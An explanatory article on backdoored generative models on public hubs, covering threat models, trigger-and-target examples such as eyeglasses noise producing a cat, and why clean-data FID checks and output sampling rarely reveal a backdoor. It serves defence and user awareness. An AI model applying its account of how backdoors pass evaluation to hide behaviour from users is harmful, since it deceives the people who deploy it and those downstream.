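# Backdoored generative models on model hubs: what a user who downloads one can and cannot detect

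## What is a pre-trained generative model, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces new data, such as pictures, sound clips or text, resembling the data it learned from. A pre-trained generative model is one that somebody else has already trained, so a user can run it immediately or adapt it to a new purpose. Developers publish such models on model hubs, which are public websites where anyone can upload and download them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. A stranger can upload a backdoored model to a hub, and a user can download it, find that it works well in testing, and keep it.

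### From noise to picture

A generative model is a mathematical function, which Rawat, Levacher and Sinn write as *G*: *Z* → *X* in *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021). *X* is the space of possible outputs, such as all colour images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and *Z* is the space of possible inputs. For many models, each input is just a list of random numbers, called noise. Training adjusts *G* until its outputs, over many random draws from *Z*, have the same statistical distribution as the real data. If the real data are photographs of faces, almost any list should produce a believable face, and different lists should produce different faces.

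Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. StyleGAN, a face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2019) built at Nvidia, has about 26 million weights, which is small by present standards. Nobody can learn what a model will do with a given input by reading its weights, as a programmer would read code.

The input can include more than noise. A text-to-image model also takes a written prompt, and Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, mention two uses in which the input is a picture: cleaning up a fuzzy image and filling in a damaged one. The noise is the easiest input to overlook because the software normally generates it without displaying it.

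Many current image generators are diffusion models. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, explain them through two processes that run in opposite directions. During training, the software takes a real image and mixes in random noise, a little more at each step, until only noise remains. The mixture at any step has a simple form:

noisy image = √*a* × original image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

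The number *a* falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at the end. A neural network receives many such mixtures, each with its step number, and learns to estimate the noise in them. Making a new image then goes like this:

1. The software draws a grid of pure random noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in the grid.
3. The software subtracts part of that estimate. In the original method it also adds back a small dose of fresh noise.
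4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with less noise left each time, until a clean image remains.

The grid in step 1 has no photograph under it, but the procedure treats it as a photograph ruined beyond recognition, and the repeated corrections produce a new picture. The original method took 1,000 steps, according to Truong and colleagues, and later methods skip most of them. Microsoft's image generator Lens, described in *Lens* (2026), uses 20 by default and 4 in a faster version. When there is a prompt, a text encoder turns it into numbers that guide the denoising, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. Because the whole process starts from the grid of noise, a peculiarity in that grid can carry through to the finished picture.

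A generative adversarial network (GAN), such as StyleGAN, turns noise into an image in a single pass. Its generator is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real, while the second network is trained to tell real images from generated ones. A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) writes the probability of response *y* given prompt *x* and weights *θ* as *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*).

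### What a download contains, and why people want one

The company Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub. Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models there in 2025, and the analyst firm theCUBE Research puts the number of model repositories at 2.96 million by August 2026. The same firm reports that 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that about 86% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

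Each model has a repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder (one that keeps a history of changes to its files). Downloading it fetches the weights, which make up nearly all of its bulk, and a configuration, usually a small text file that the software uses to arrange the weights into a working network. According to Hugging Face's guide to its Diffusers library, an image generator has several components, so its repository has several subfolders, each with its own weights and, where needed, its own configuration. Some repositories also contain program code for designs that the standard software does not cover. That code runs only if the user switches on a particular setting, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises doing so only if the user trusts the repository and has read its code.

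People download models because training them takes a lot of computing time. Rawat and colleagues give StyleGAN as an example of a model that ordinary users would probably have to get from someone else, because training it reportedly takes more than 41 days on one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Karras and colleagues, who created StyleGAN, reported that training their starting configuration took about a week on eight of these GPUs, or about 56 GPU-days, which is the same order of magnitude.

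StyleGAN is now old, and cheap to train compared with newer models. *Lens*, a paper about training an image generator economically, reports 192,000 hours of training on the more powerful A100 processor, or about 22 years on a single one. It gives 314,000 hours, on even faster processors, for a competing model, Z-Image. Training also takes large amounts of data and specialised skill, according to Rawat and colleagues.

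A developer can also fine-tune a published model, which means continuing its training briefly on new data, and then publish the result. Chou and colleagues cite Waifu Diffusion, which a third party fine-tuned from the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion. Even the Lens team, which had Microsoft's computers to use, took the component that compresses and decodes images from one published model and the language encoder from another, and left the weights of both unchanged. A model on a hub may therefore contain the work of several parties its user has never heard of. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all such outside material fully. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* closes a multi-year programme on backdoor detection at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

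### The eyeglasses and the cat

Chou and colleagues provide a harmless example of a backdoor in a diffusion model. They altered a public face generator that Google had released, which was trained on a collection of face photographs called CelebA-HQ. The altered model still generates faces from plain random noise. But if someone adds the pattern of a pair of eyeglasses to the noise, the model generates the same picture of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looks like.

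In the terms used for every backdoor, the eyeglasses pattern is the trigger, and the cat is the target, meaning the output or behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. The pattern is in the starting noise and is unrelated to whether the person in the generated picture wears glasses. Plain noise, which does not contain the trigger, is a clean input. A user who runs the model normally and lets the software draw the noise gets faces.

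Chou and colleagues chose the cat as a proof of concept for cases in which the target is an inappropriate image. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images*, an article for general readers about the same work, mentions skewed search results and sabotaged image-editing software as possible uses of such a backdoor.

Rawat and colleagues' general definition of a backdoored generator has two conditions. On ordinary random inputs, the generator's outputs must follow the distribution of the real data. On trigger inputs, they must follow a different distribution that the attacker chose. A backdoored model can therefore still be good at its intended task, such as generating faces.

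The definition applies to language models with little change. The trigger is part of the prompt and may be a particular word or a style of writing, according to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The target may be a behaviour rather than a single fixed picture, as it was for the face generator. Reese and colleagues describe test models that answered a question correctly and then, if the trigger was present, added an advertisement for a fictional product. These models wrote new advertisements to suit the question, beyond the ones in their training data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds that the attacker also wants the behaviour to stay undetected during standard evaluation and remain available after the user deploys the model.

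### What people confuse with a backdoor

The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that gives an attacker control of a machine. IBM Research's article uses that comparison to explain model backdoors and at one point refers to "injected code" in a model. The comparison helps up to a point, but the altered face generator differs from the original in its numbers and contains no malicious code.

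Malware in a model file is a separate danger. PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, traditionally stored weights in the pickle format, and a pickle file can contain code that runs on the user's computer when the file is loaded. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes pickle as insecure and recommends a newer format, safetensors, which stores the weights and a description of them but no code. Safetensors protects the computer from such code, but it doesn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves, where a malware scan won't detect it.

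Attackers can also insert a backdoor by tampering with training data, without publishing a model themselves. Developers train large models on material collected from the open internet, so someone who plants doctored examples there may get a backdoor into an honest developer's model. Reese and colleagues warn that even training a model in-house is therefore not complete protection, because researchers have already demonstrated the poisoning of web-scale data and no developer can check every sample in a modern training set. Papers do not clearly separate this case from that of a malicious publisher, because both may produce the same kind of backdoor and a malicious publisher may well use doctored data too. The difference is whether the publisher knows about the backdoor. A user who downloads a model from an attacker has trusted the wrong party, but a trustworthy publisher whose data was poisoned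 by an outsider can answer every question truthfully and still distribute a backdoored model.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer tried to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions. It does not alter the model. Truong and colleagues make the same distinction for image generators, where an attacker who cannot change the weights may still craft an input that makes a model without a backdoor produce sensitive content. The writer of a jailbreak searches for a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas the maker of a backdoor creates the weakness and knows the trigger beforehand. The person typing a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden output, while the user of a backdoored model did not ask for the target output and does not know that it exists. Even so, the two can look alike from the outside, as Reese and colleagues found with image classifiers,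 models that sort pictures into categories. When a small patch on a picture causes a strong error, the patch may be a trigger, or it may be an adversarial example, an input that someone optimised after training to fool a model that has no backdoor.

Ordinary defects are the hardest thing to distinguish from a backdoor. If every cow in a model's training images stands on grass, the model may come to rely on the grass, which then works rather like a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues, who call backdoors "trojans", call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans and warn that an attacker may be able to exploit them just like deliberate ones. The test team in their programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and had to make the models as accurate and robust as it reasonably could because detectors kept reporting plain errors as backdoors. Even then, false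 alarms remained a major issue. A user who gets one strange output from a downloaded model cannot tell from that output alone whether anyone intended it.

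## Who are the two parties, and what does each know and check?

Security researchers usually start with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and can do, and what the other side knows. In the standard threat model for downloaded generative models, an attacker publishes a backdoored model, and a user downloads it and keeps it if its quality on clean inputs is good enough. The details matter because a user who has no training data or cannot read the weights may be unable to find a backdoor that another user could. Most of these details come from older work on classifiers, and some changed in the move to generative models.

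### From a hired trainer to a stranger's upload

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who needs a neural network and a trainer who supplies it. The networks in the paper were image classifiers, including one for American traffic signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a certain sticker on it. The paper considers users who depend on a trainer through either outsourced training or transfer learning.

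In outsourced training, the user settles the network's design and the training data, and leaves it to someone with more computers to find the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and so keeps back some labelled examples, which the trainer never sees. The user accepts the returned network only if

accuracy on the held-back examples ≥ target accuracy

Gu and colleagues list three possible sources for the target accuracy: the user's own knowledge or requirements, the accuracy of a simpler model the user trained in-house, and an agreement with the trainer. The trainer may do anything during training, even set weights by hand, but must return weights that fit the architecture the user asked for.

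In transfer learning, the user downloads a trained network from an online repository and retrains part of it for a related task. This is much closer to what happens on a model hub. In Gu and colleagues' example, the user retrains the American traffic sign classifier to recognize Swedish signs. A user without private test data has to rely on the public validation data that came with the network. The attacker's task is also harder, because the backdoor must survive the retraining. *Patronus* (2025) still uses this case for language models, with an attacker who keeps benchmark scores high so that the model passes users' performance checks.

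Accuracy in this sense means little for a generative model, because there is no correct face for a given list of random numbers. Rawat and colleagues, who formalised the threat for generative models in 2021, therefore stated the attacker's aims as the two conditions on output distributions described earlier, calling the one for trigger inputs "target fidelity" and the one for ordinary inputs "attack stealth". Their user can inspect the whole model, may have some of the training data, and may have some idea of what the target looks like, but knows nothing about the trigger and lacks the means to train such a model from scratch. They set no minimum score that the model must reach for the user to accept it. In their account, the attacker wants the victim to notice nothing in normal operation.

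In 2022, Chou and colleagues restored the acceptance threshold in a version of this setup for diffusion models. The user downloads a model that its publisher describes as trained on a particular dataset, generates images, and measures their quality against that dataset. The user accepts the model if its score is similar to or better than the one the attacker described. Chou and colleagues still called this an "outsourced training attack", although the user doesn't hire anyone to train the model. The difference matters because a user who outsources training picks the design and the data and can set the target accuracy independently, while someone who downloads a finished diffusion model may get all three from the attacker.

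Later work often follows the threat model in *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023). It gives the user a subset of the clean training data and changes the pass mark from the advertised score to whatever score the user expects, such as that of a model without a backdoor. It also allows the trigger to be in a written prompt as well as in the starting noise.

### What each party wants, has and knows

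The table sets out the 2023 scenario, with Rawat and colleagues' assumptions about what the user can read and know.

| | Attacker | User |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To publish a model with high utility and high specificity | To get a good model without the cost of training one |
| Access | Full control of training, including the data and the choice of starting model | The downloaded weights and a subset of the clean training data |
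| Knowledge | The trigger, the target, and the dataset and score on the model's page | The advertised dataset and score; nothing about the trigger, and perhaps a guess at the target |
| Limits | No control over the standard software that the user runs the model with | Too little data, computing power or skill to train a comparable model |
| Check before going ahead | Utility on clean inputs, and specificity on inputs with the trigger | Utility on clean inputs |

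A user with white-box access can read a model's weights and follow its internal computations, while a user with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has white-box access in principle, but using it takes skill and suitable software.

The acceptance rule needs a number. For images the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better, so the user keeps the model if

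FID against clean training data ≤ advertised or expected FID

The user may also look at some of the generated pictures and compute the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, where higher is better. Chou and colleagues (2022) also allow the user to accept a model whose score is only "similar" to the advertised one. They don't define how close it has to be, so a user who gets a slightly worse result than promised has to decide whether the gap matters.

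Utility is how well the model does its advertised job on clean inputs. In the 2023 version, the attacker wants utility to be at least as high as that of a model without a backdoor. Specificity is how reliably the trigger produces the target. When the target is one fixed picture, Chou and colleagues measure specificity by averaging the squared pixel differences between that picture and the one the model generates. A small average means high specificity. Utility and specificity correspond closely to Rawat and colleagues' stealth and fidelity.

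The user cannot measure specificity, because that requires the trigger. Truong and Le (2025) point out in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* that defenders typically have no list of candidate triggers to try either, although some published detection methods assume they do.

An attacker who publishes a diffusion model can run the user's test before releasing it. The publisher names the dataset that the user will test against, so the publisher can compute much the same score in advance and withhold any model that would fail. The trainer in Gu and colleagues' outsourced case could not be sure of passing, because the trainer never saw the examples the user held back for testing. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, the attacker releases the model only if its clean images are as good as announced and the trigger works. Backdoored models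 that reach a hub will therefore tend to pass the user's test.

### One download, step by step

Suppose a small design studio finds a face-generating model on a hub. It starts by reading the model card, which is the model's documentation page. The card names a public collection of photographs as the training data and gives an FID of, say, 8. Unless the studio can confirm these claims elsewhere, it is taking the publisher's word for them. Hugging Face's *Evaluate documentation* warns that the scores on model cards often come from the model's author rather than from the community.

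Some scores on Hugging Face have better support. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes an unfinished feature that displays benchmark scores with badges. A "verified" badge means the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's computing service with particular testing software. A "community" badge means somebody has proposed a score that the model's owner has not yet merged into the repository. The example benchmarks are sets of questions for language models, so neither badge is likely to help a studio confirm an FID.

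Next the studio downloads the files, trusting that they are the ones the publisher tested. A published hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does, can help the studio check this. In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models, and found a model whose published hash did not match the download. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that its author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries listed no hash. Even a matching hash would only show that the studio had received the file the publisher meant to send, because an attacker can publish a correct hash for a backdoored model.

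The studio then generates a few thousand faces from noise that the software draws. The staff look through the pictures and see ordinary faces. If the publisher has given special instructions for drawing the noise, the studio also relies on them. Rawat and colleagues advise treating a non-standard noise distribution from a supplier as a potential red flag.

To compute the FID, the studio fetches the photographs named on the card and compares the generated faces with them. Suppose the result is 8.1. This is the most reliable fact the studio has about the model, because the studio measured it itself, using real photographs it obtained independently. But the attacker supplied the advertised score of 8 that the studio compares it with. If the backdoor had slightly damaged the model, the attacker could have advertised a slightly worse score.

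The studio could instead take its pass mark from another source, such as the published score of a well-known model trained on the same photographs, as the 2023 version of the rule allows. With an independent pass mark, the studio would detect a poor model even if the model's description reported its poor score accurately, but it would not detect a backdoored model that generates faces as well as the well-known one does.

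When the studio accepts the model, it trusts that the model will behave on untested inputs as it did on the tested ones. A good score on clean inputs is weak evidence for that.

### Users who have less, and users who build more

The studio could run its test because the training data were public and the card named them. Many users cannot do the same because the model's training data are not disclosed. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a count by Pepe and colleagues in which only 14% of 159,000 models on Hugging Face disclosed their training datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which examined machine-readable records of what went into about 98,000 models, found the dataset field filled in for 39%. The two counts used different samples and methods, so the higher figure may not mean that disclosure has improved. Even when a dataset is named,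 the user may not be able to obtain it. A user without the training data can still compare the generated faces with another collection of photographs, but FID depends on the collection used, so the result would not be comparable with the score on the card.

Other researchers assume that the user cannot see the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), which is about language models, assumes a defender who has downloaded a model from a public repository but has no access to its weights or training data and does not know the trigger. The paper argues that people who download models usually cannot inspect the data or compare the model with the original weights, and can only interact with it. It is fair to assume that they lack the original weights, but they can read the ones they downloaded. The assumption better describes a user who lacks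 the skill to read the weights, or a customer who uses the model through a company's website.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) considers a case where it is more natural for the person checking the model to lack access to its weights. A service provider unknowingly downloads a backdoored diffusion model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it to the public. An outside auditor, such as a government agency, then has to assess the service using logs of the generation process, which contain more than a customer sees but less than the provider could read. The paper calls this grey-box analysis. Rawat and colleagues found that a crude kind of backdoor is easy to spot in a model's structure but virtually undetectable from the outputs alone.

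The user may also make the downloaded model part of a larger system. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, consider diffusion models that remove adversarial tampering from pictures before the pictures go to a classifier. Their victim checks that the downloaded model does what the attacker claimed, then connects it to a classifier that the attacker neither knows nor controls. A careful user has two things to test, because the model must leave ordinary pictures recognisable and also remove the tampering from doctored ones. The backdoor does its damage in the classifier's answers, which a check of the diffusion model alone would not examine.

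*TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a user who downloads a generator to make extra training images for another model. The generator's FID is close to normal, but some of its images are subtly wrong and damage the model trained on them. The paper also argues that a trigger placed in the starting noise has little practical value, because attackers cannot reach that noise on a victim's machine. Truong and Le imagine a start-up that builds a compromised model into a paid service, whose customers then receive harmful or copyright-infringing pictures. In such cases, the people harmed by a bad decision to accept a model had no part in it and may not know which model they are using.

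### Do hub users run such checks?

The best evidence about what people do with downloaded models comes from interviews and surveys, and it mostly concerns language models and classifiers rather than image generators. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who used Hugging Face. The interviewees described a process that partly resembles the scenario: they downloaded a few candidate models, fine-tuned them, tested them on their own task and compared the results. So some users do run a utility check, but they use their own data and judge each model against the other candidates. They therefore depend less on the publisher's claims than Chou and colleagues' user does. But the interviewees were probably more expert than most users, because Jiang and colleagues approached the people who had contributed the most models to the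 hub.

Nine of the 12 said that claimed and actual performance often differ, and two had sometimes failed to reproduce results even when they followed the author's steps and used the same hardware. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks. Such experience should make users sceptical of advertised scores, but it may also make them miss signs of tampering, because they will probably attribute a disappointing score to an exaggerated model card.

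Often the user has no advertised score to compare with. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that sort text into positive, negative and neutral, and found that about 60% had no reported score. Of those that had one, about 88% scored lower than reported when the researchers tested them. Almost none of the cards gave details of the data behind the score, so the researchers had to use substitute datasets from similar fields. A model can easily do worse on unfamiliar data even if its reported score was honest, so the results don't establish the paper's conclusion that publishers overstated performance. The missing scores are the more serious problem for the acceptance rule. Some models lack even a card, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found one for only 67% of the models on Hugging Face.

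Studies differ on what users do instead. Almost all of Jiang and colleagues' interviewees stressed popularity, and most used it to choose between models because they took it as a sign of the community's trust. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 developers who had used language models from Hugging Face in their software. Only 14% rated download statistics as critical when choosing a model and 8% rated "likes" as critical, compared with 26% for benchmark results, 38% for documentation and 40% for the model's size. When documentation was missing, the developers turned to other websites, signals from the community and their own testing. They may not be typical, since the researchers had sent 1,838 invitations. Popularity is a poor substitute for a test in any case, since Kadasi and colleagues found at best a weak link between a model's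 downloads and its performance.

This evidence supports the scenario's basic assumptions that people download models from strangers, have the weights, and have no reason to know a trigger. The scenario also assumes that the user has clean training data and computes a score against it, which probably describes a more careful person than the average hub user. This makes the scenario a fairly demanding test of a backdoor, because a model that satisfies such a user would also satisfy one who glances at a dozen pictures. However, real users can be harder to fool when they fine-tune a model before judging it, as many do, because fine-tuning may remove a backdoor that would have passed the check at download.

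## Why can a backdoored model pass a quality check on clean data?

The argument that the utility check can miss a backdoor has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The check measures average quality over the outputs from clean inputs.
2. Inputs that contain the trigger almost never occur among those clean inputs.
3. Two models can therefore get the same score and still behave differently when someone supplies the trigger.

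Suppose somebody could copy a face generator exactly, except that one particular grid of noise produced a cat instead of a face. The copy and the original would get identical scores on every test that didn't happen to draw that grid. In practice, the attacker usually changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary pictures, so those pictures may get worse, and inputs that resemble the trigger may produce strange results. A user might notice either side effect, and several research groups have measured how large these effects are.

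### What FID averages over

FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares two collections of pictures and gives no score to any single picture. In their 2022 paper, Chou and colleagues compared 10,000 generated pictures with the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The calculation has four steps:

1. An existing image classifier, Inception, turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, that describe what is in it.
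2. The software averages the lists, which gives *m*₁ for the real pictures and *m*₂ for the generated ones.
3. For each collection, it also works out how much every feature varies and which features rise and fall together. These numbers form a covariance matrix, *C*₁ for the real pictures and *C*₂ for the generated ones.
4. It combines the averages and the matrices into one score:

FID = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖² + Tr(*C*₁ + *C*₂ − 2√(*C*₁*C*₂))

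The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. In the second term, √ is the square root of a matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A generator whose pictures are typically blurry tends to do badly on the first term, while one that produces the same excellent face every time does badly on the second because its pictures don't vary enough.

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

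(difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

A simplified version of FID with only one feature shows how little a few odd pictures affect the score. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real pictures. The generator's pictures match this exactly, except for some odd ones with a value of 10, far outside the normal range. If one picture in ten is odd, the score rises from 0 to about 5.6. If one in 1,000 is odd, it rises to only 0.0024, and a single odd picture among 10,000 raises it to 0.000025. The real calculation uses 2,048 features, and a very strange picture may differ from the others in many of them, so its effect can be larger. But FID also changes a little whenever the user generates a new set of pictures, and that variation can easily hide the effect of one picture.

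The first premise is therefore true of FID, and also of the CLIP score, which rates how well pictures match their prompts and which users average over many pictures. Researchers who study backdoors do not expect such scores to reveal a backdoor. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which proposes a defence for people who merge diffusion models, computes FID only from samples without a trigger. It measures specificity in a separate test, which a user can't run without the trigger.

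A model's FID can be almost the same whether or not its backdoor works reliably. In 2022, Chou and colleagues built two models with the same trigger and the same target, and the models' FIDs were 8.53 and 8.89. In the first model, the trigger often failed, and the average squared pixel difference between the model's output and the target was 0.158. In the second, the difference was about 0.00001, so the trigger produced a nearly perfect copy of the target.

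### The odds of seeing an odd output

A user who looks at the pictures one by one does not depend on an average. For this user, what matters is whether an odd picture turns up at all. If each random draw has a probability *p* of producing one, the chance of getting at least one in *n* draws is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Frequency of odd outputs | Chance of at least one in 10,000 draws | Chance of at least one in 1,000,000 draws |
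|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 63% |

An output that occurs once in 1,000 draws is almost certain to appear in 10,000 samples, about ten times on average. Those ten pictures would barely change the FID, so a user who computes the score and deletes the pictures without looking at them may delete evidence of the backdoor.

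A user who inspects 10,000 random outputs and finds nothing odd can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 outputs are odd. This is useful for ordinary defects, because a defect that rare will seldom bother anyone. It is much less reassuring about a backdoor, because an attacker who can supply the trigger does not have to wait for it to come up by chance.

The calculation assumes that somebody looks at every picture and recognises an odd one. At one picture per second, 10,000 pictures take almost three hours and a million take more than eleven days without a break. A cat among faces is easy to spot, but Rawat and colleagues also describe targets that resemble the model's normal output. A model meant to generate anonymised records could have real people's personal details as its target, and a model meant to generate unbiased data could have data biased against a disadvantaged group.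 A person could look at one of these outputs and see nothing wrong.

The second premise has to change for text-to-image models, because the user draws the noise at random but chooses the prompts. Testers commonly take prompts from a dataset's captions. A trigger string that no caption contains will never appear in the test, however many pictures the user generates, whereas a trigger that is a common word may appear many times. The table above cannot be used here, because nobody can say how likely an unknown trigger is to appear in a chosen list of prompts.

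### Two propositions about stumbling on a backdoor

Rawat and colleagues examined the second premise mathematically for generators that turn random noise into data. They defined "detection probability" as the chance that a random clean input produces an output that could not have come from the real data.

Their first proposition states two requirements for a perfect backdoor. There must be at least as many trigger inputs as target outputs, because the model gives only one output for each input. If the targets are entirely different from the real data, as cats are from faces, the trigger inputs must also have a total probability of zero under normal sampling. Otherwise some users would get a cat by chance, and the model's ordinary outputs would no longer follow the distribution of the real data.

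A probability of zero does not mean that the event is impossible. If someone throws a dart at a line, the probability that it lands on any exact point chosen beforehand is zero, although it must land on some point. (Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the probability is extremely small rather than zero.)

The second proposition is more encouraging for the user. It has four conditions:

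- The trigger is among the inputs that normal sampling could produce.
- There is a gap between the target outputs and the real data, so that no picture belongs to both or lies right on the border.
- The model is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output.
- The trigger produces the target.

Under these conditions, the detection probability is greater than zero because inputs very close to the trigger must produce outputs very close to the target. These inputs form a small region around the trigger, and a region, unlike a single point, has a positive probability. As inputs move from the trigger towards ordinary ones, the outputs must also pass through pictures that are neither cats nor faces. Standard neural networks are continuous, so no backdoor that meets the other three conditions can be perfectly hidden from someone who samples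 for long enough.

A backdoored model can pass a quality check on clean data because random inputs may almost never trigger the backdoor. Rawat and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose input is a list of 128 random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If the model produces odd outputs only when all 128 numbers are positive, the chance that any given output is odd is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. A person who had generated a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing a single odd one. This is only an illustration, and the probability for a real model could be far higher or lower.

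The second proposition doesn't cover every backdoor. It doesn't apply if the target resembles the real data, because there is then no gap between the two. It also guarantees nothing if normal sampling can't produce the trigger, or if the network contains an abrupt switch, such as the crude backdoor mentioned earlier that is easy to spot in a model's structure. Separate proofs address whether any other kind of test could rule out a backdoor.

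### Looking at a million outputs

Rawat and colleagues also tested large-scale sampling, which they call brute-force output inspection. They used three small image generators without backdoors and 11 backdoored versions of them. Two of the three generated handwritten digits, and the third generated pictures like those in CIFAR-10. The backdoor's target was a cartoon of a devil's face, which looks nothing like the digits or the CIFAR-10 pictures.

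Researchers drew a million outputs from each model and recorded how close the nearest one came to the devil image, measured by the sum of squared pixel differences. The test favored detection by sampling, because the researchers knew which image to look for and a user wouldn't.

In eight of the 11 backdoored models, the nearest output was about as far from the devil as the clean model's nearest output. For one digit generator, the distance was 1,820 without a backdoor and 1,814 in two of the backdoored versions. The other three models did show a difference:

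| Generator | Nearest output, clean model | Nearest output, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,820 | 882 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, first backdoor | 1,078 | 857 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures, second backdoor | 1,078 | 337 |

In these cases the backdoor had apparently affected ordinary outputs. Even the closest picture was at a distance of 337 from the target, compared with only about 1 when the same model received the trigger. It is unclear whether a person would have noticed that picture among a million. Rawat and colleagues conclude that brute-force inspection becomes ineffective against large models even with a million samples.

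They still recommend sampling extensively and looking closely at any outputs that deviate from the normal ones. A user doesn't have to view a million pictures, because software can pick out those furthest from every training picture, or group similar outputs and select those that fit no group well. Searching the weights for an input that acts as a trigger is a different method, with different strengths.

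The three models that inspection could distinguish also had somewhat worse FIDs than their clean counterparts. But the digit generator with the worst FID in the main comparison, 9.71 against 7.68 for the clean model, showed no sign of the devil image in a million outputs. Inspection and FID are sensitive to different side effects, so both checks are worth doing.

### How backdoored models score

The argument shows only that a backdoored model *can* score as well as a clean one. To test whether such models do, researchers compare a model's FID with and without a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues did this for their small generators, and Chou and colleagues did it for two diffusion models released by Google. A more recent example, *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), studies backdoors in the text encoders of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because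 the rows use different data and types of model.

| Source | Model | FID without backdoor | FID with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | GAN, handwritten digits | 7.68 | 6.98 to 9.71 (4 versions) |
| Rawat and colleagues | Variational autoencoder (another type of generator), handwritten digits | 35.77 | 35.78 to 36.47 (3 versions) |
| Rawat and colleagues | GAN, CIFAR-10 | 51.43 | 51.52 to 54.31 (4 versions) |
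| Chou and colleagues | Diffusion model, CIFAR-10 | 14.83 | 7.22 to 55.42 (70 versions) |
| Chou and colleagues | Diffusion model, CelebA-HQ faces | 8.43 | 7.25 to 7.51 (6 versions) |
| *Tuning Just Enough* | Stable Diffusion 3 | 24.46 | 24.51 to 26.04 (11 versions) |

In the first three rows, most backdoored versions score within a few per cent of the clean model, and two of the digit generators score better than it. Rawat and colleagues describe the scores of the one method they took from other researchers as only marginally poorer, but this understates the difference on the digits, where its FID was 27% higher. For StyleGAN, they instead compared 10,000 faces from the original and the backdoored model and found that pixel values differed by just over 2% on average. A user who has only the backdoored model cannot make that comparison.

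Of the 70 backdoored CIFAR-10 diffusion models, 60 had a better FID than the clean model they started from, although in some of those 60 the trigger still failed much of the time. All six backdoored face generators also had a better FID, including the one with the eyeglasses trigger and cat target. A user who strictly followed the acceptance rule would have chosen one of these improved copies over Google's original.

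The improvement has no clear explanation, because all of these models had received extra training, which can improve a model with or without a backdoor. The right comparison is with a clean model given the same amount of extra training on clean data. Chou and colleagues made such a model for CIFAR-10 and report its FID as about 28.59, which they call better than the original's. But lower is better and the original scored 14.83, so either the figure or the description must be wrong. The backdoored models did far better than this clean model if 28.59 is correct. If the clean model instead scored below 14.83, the backdoors may have reduced image quality while the extra training hid the loss. This uncertainty matters little to a user at download, who sees only the final score.

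In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with nine configurations of the software that carries out the denoising steps. With one of the target pictures, the backdoored models had better FID scores than the clean model under every configuration, except when the researchers had altered the model very heavily. Even in the most extreme case, the FID was only about 10% worse. The good scores therefore did not depend on one way of generating pictures.

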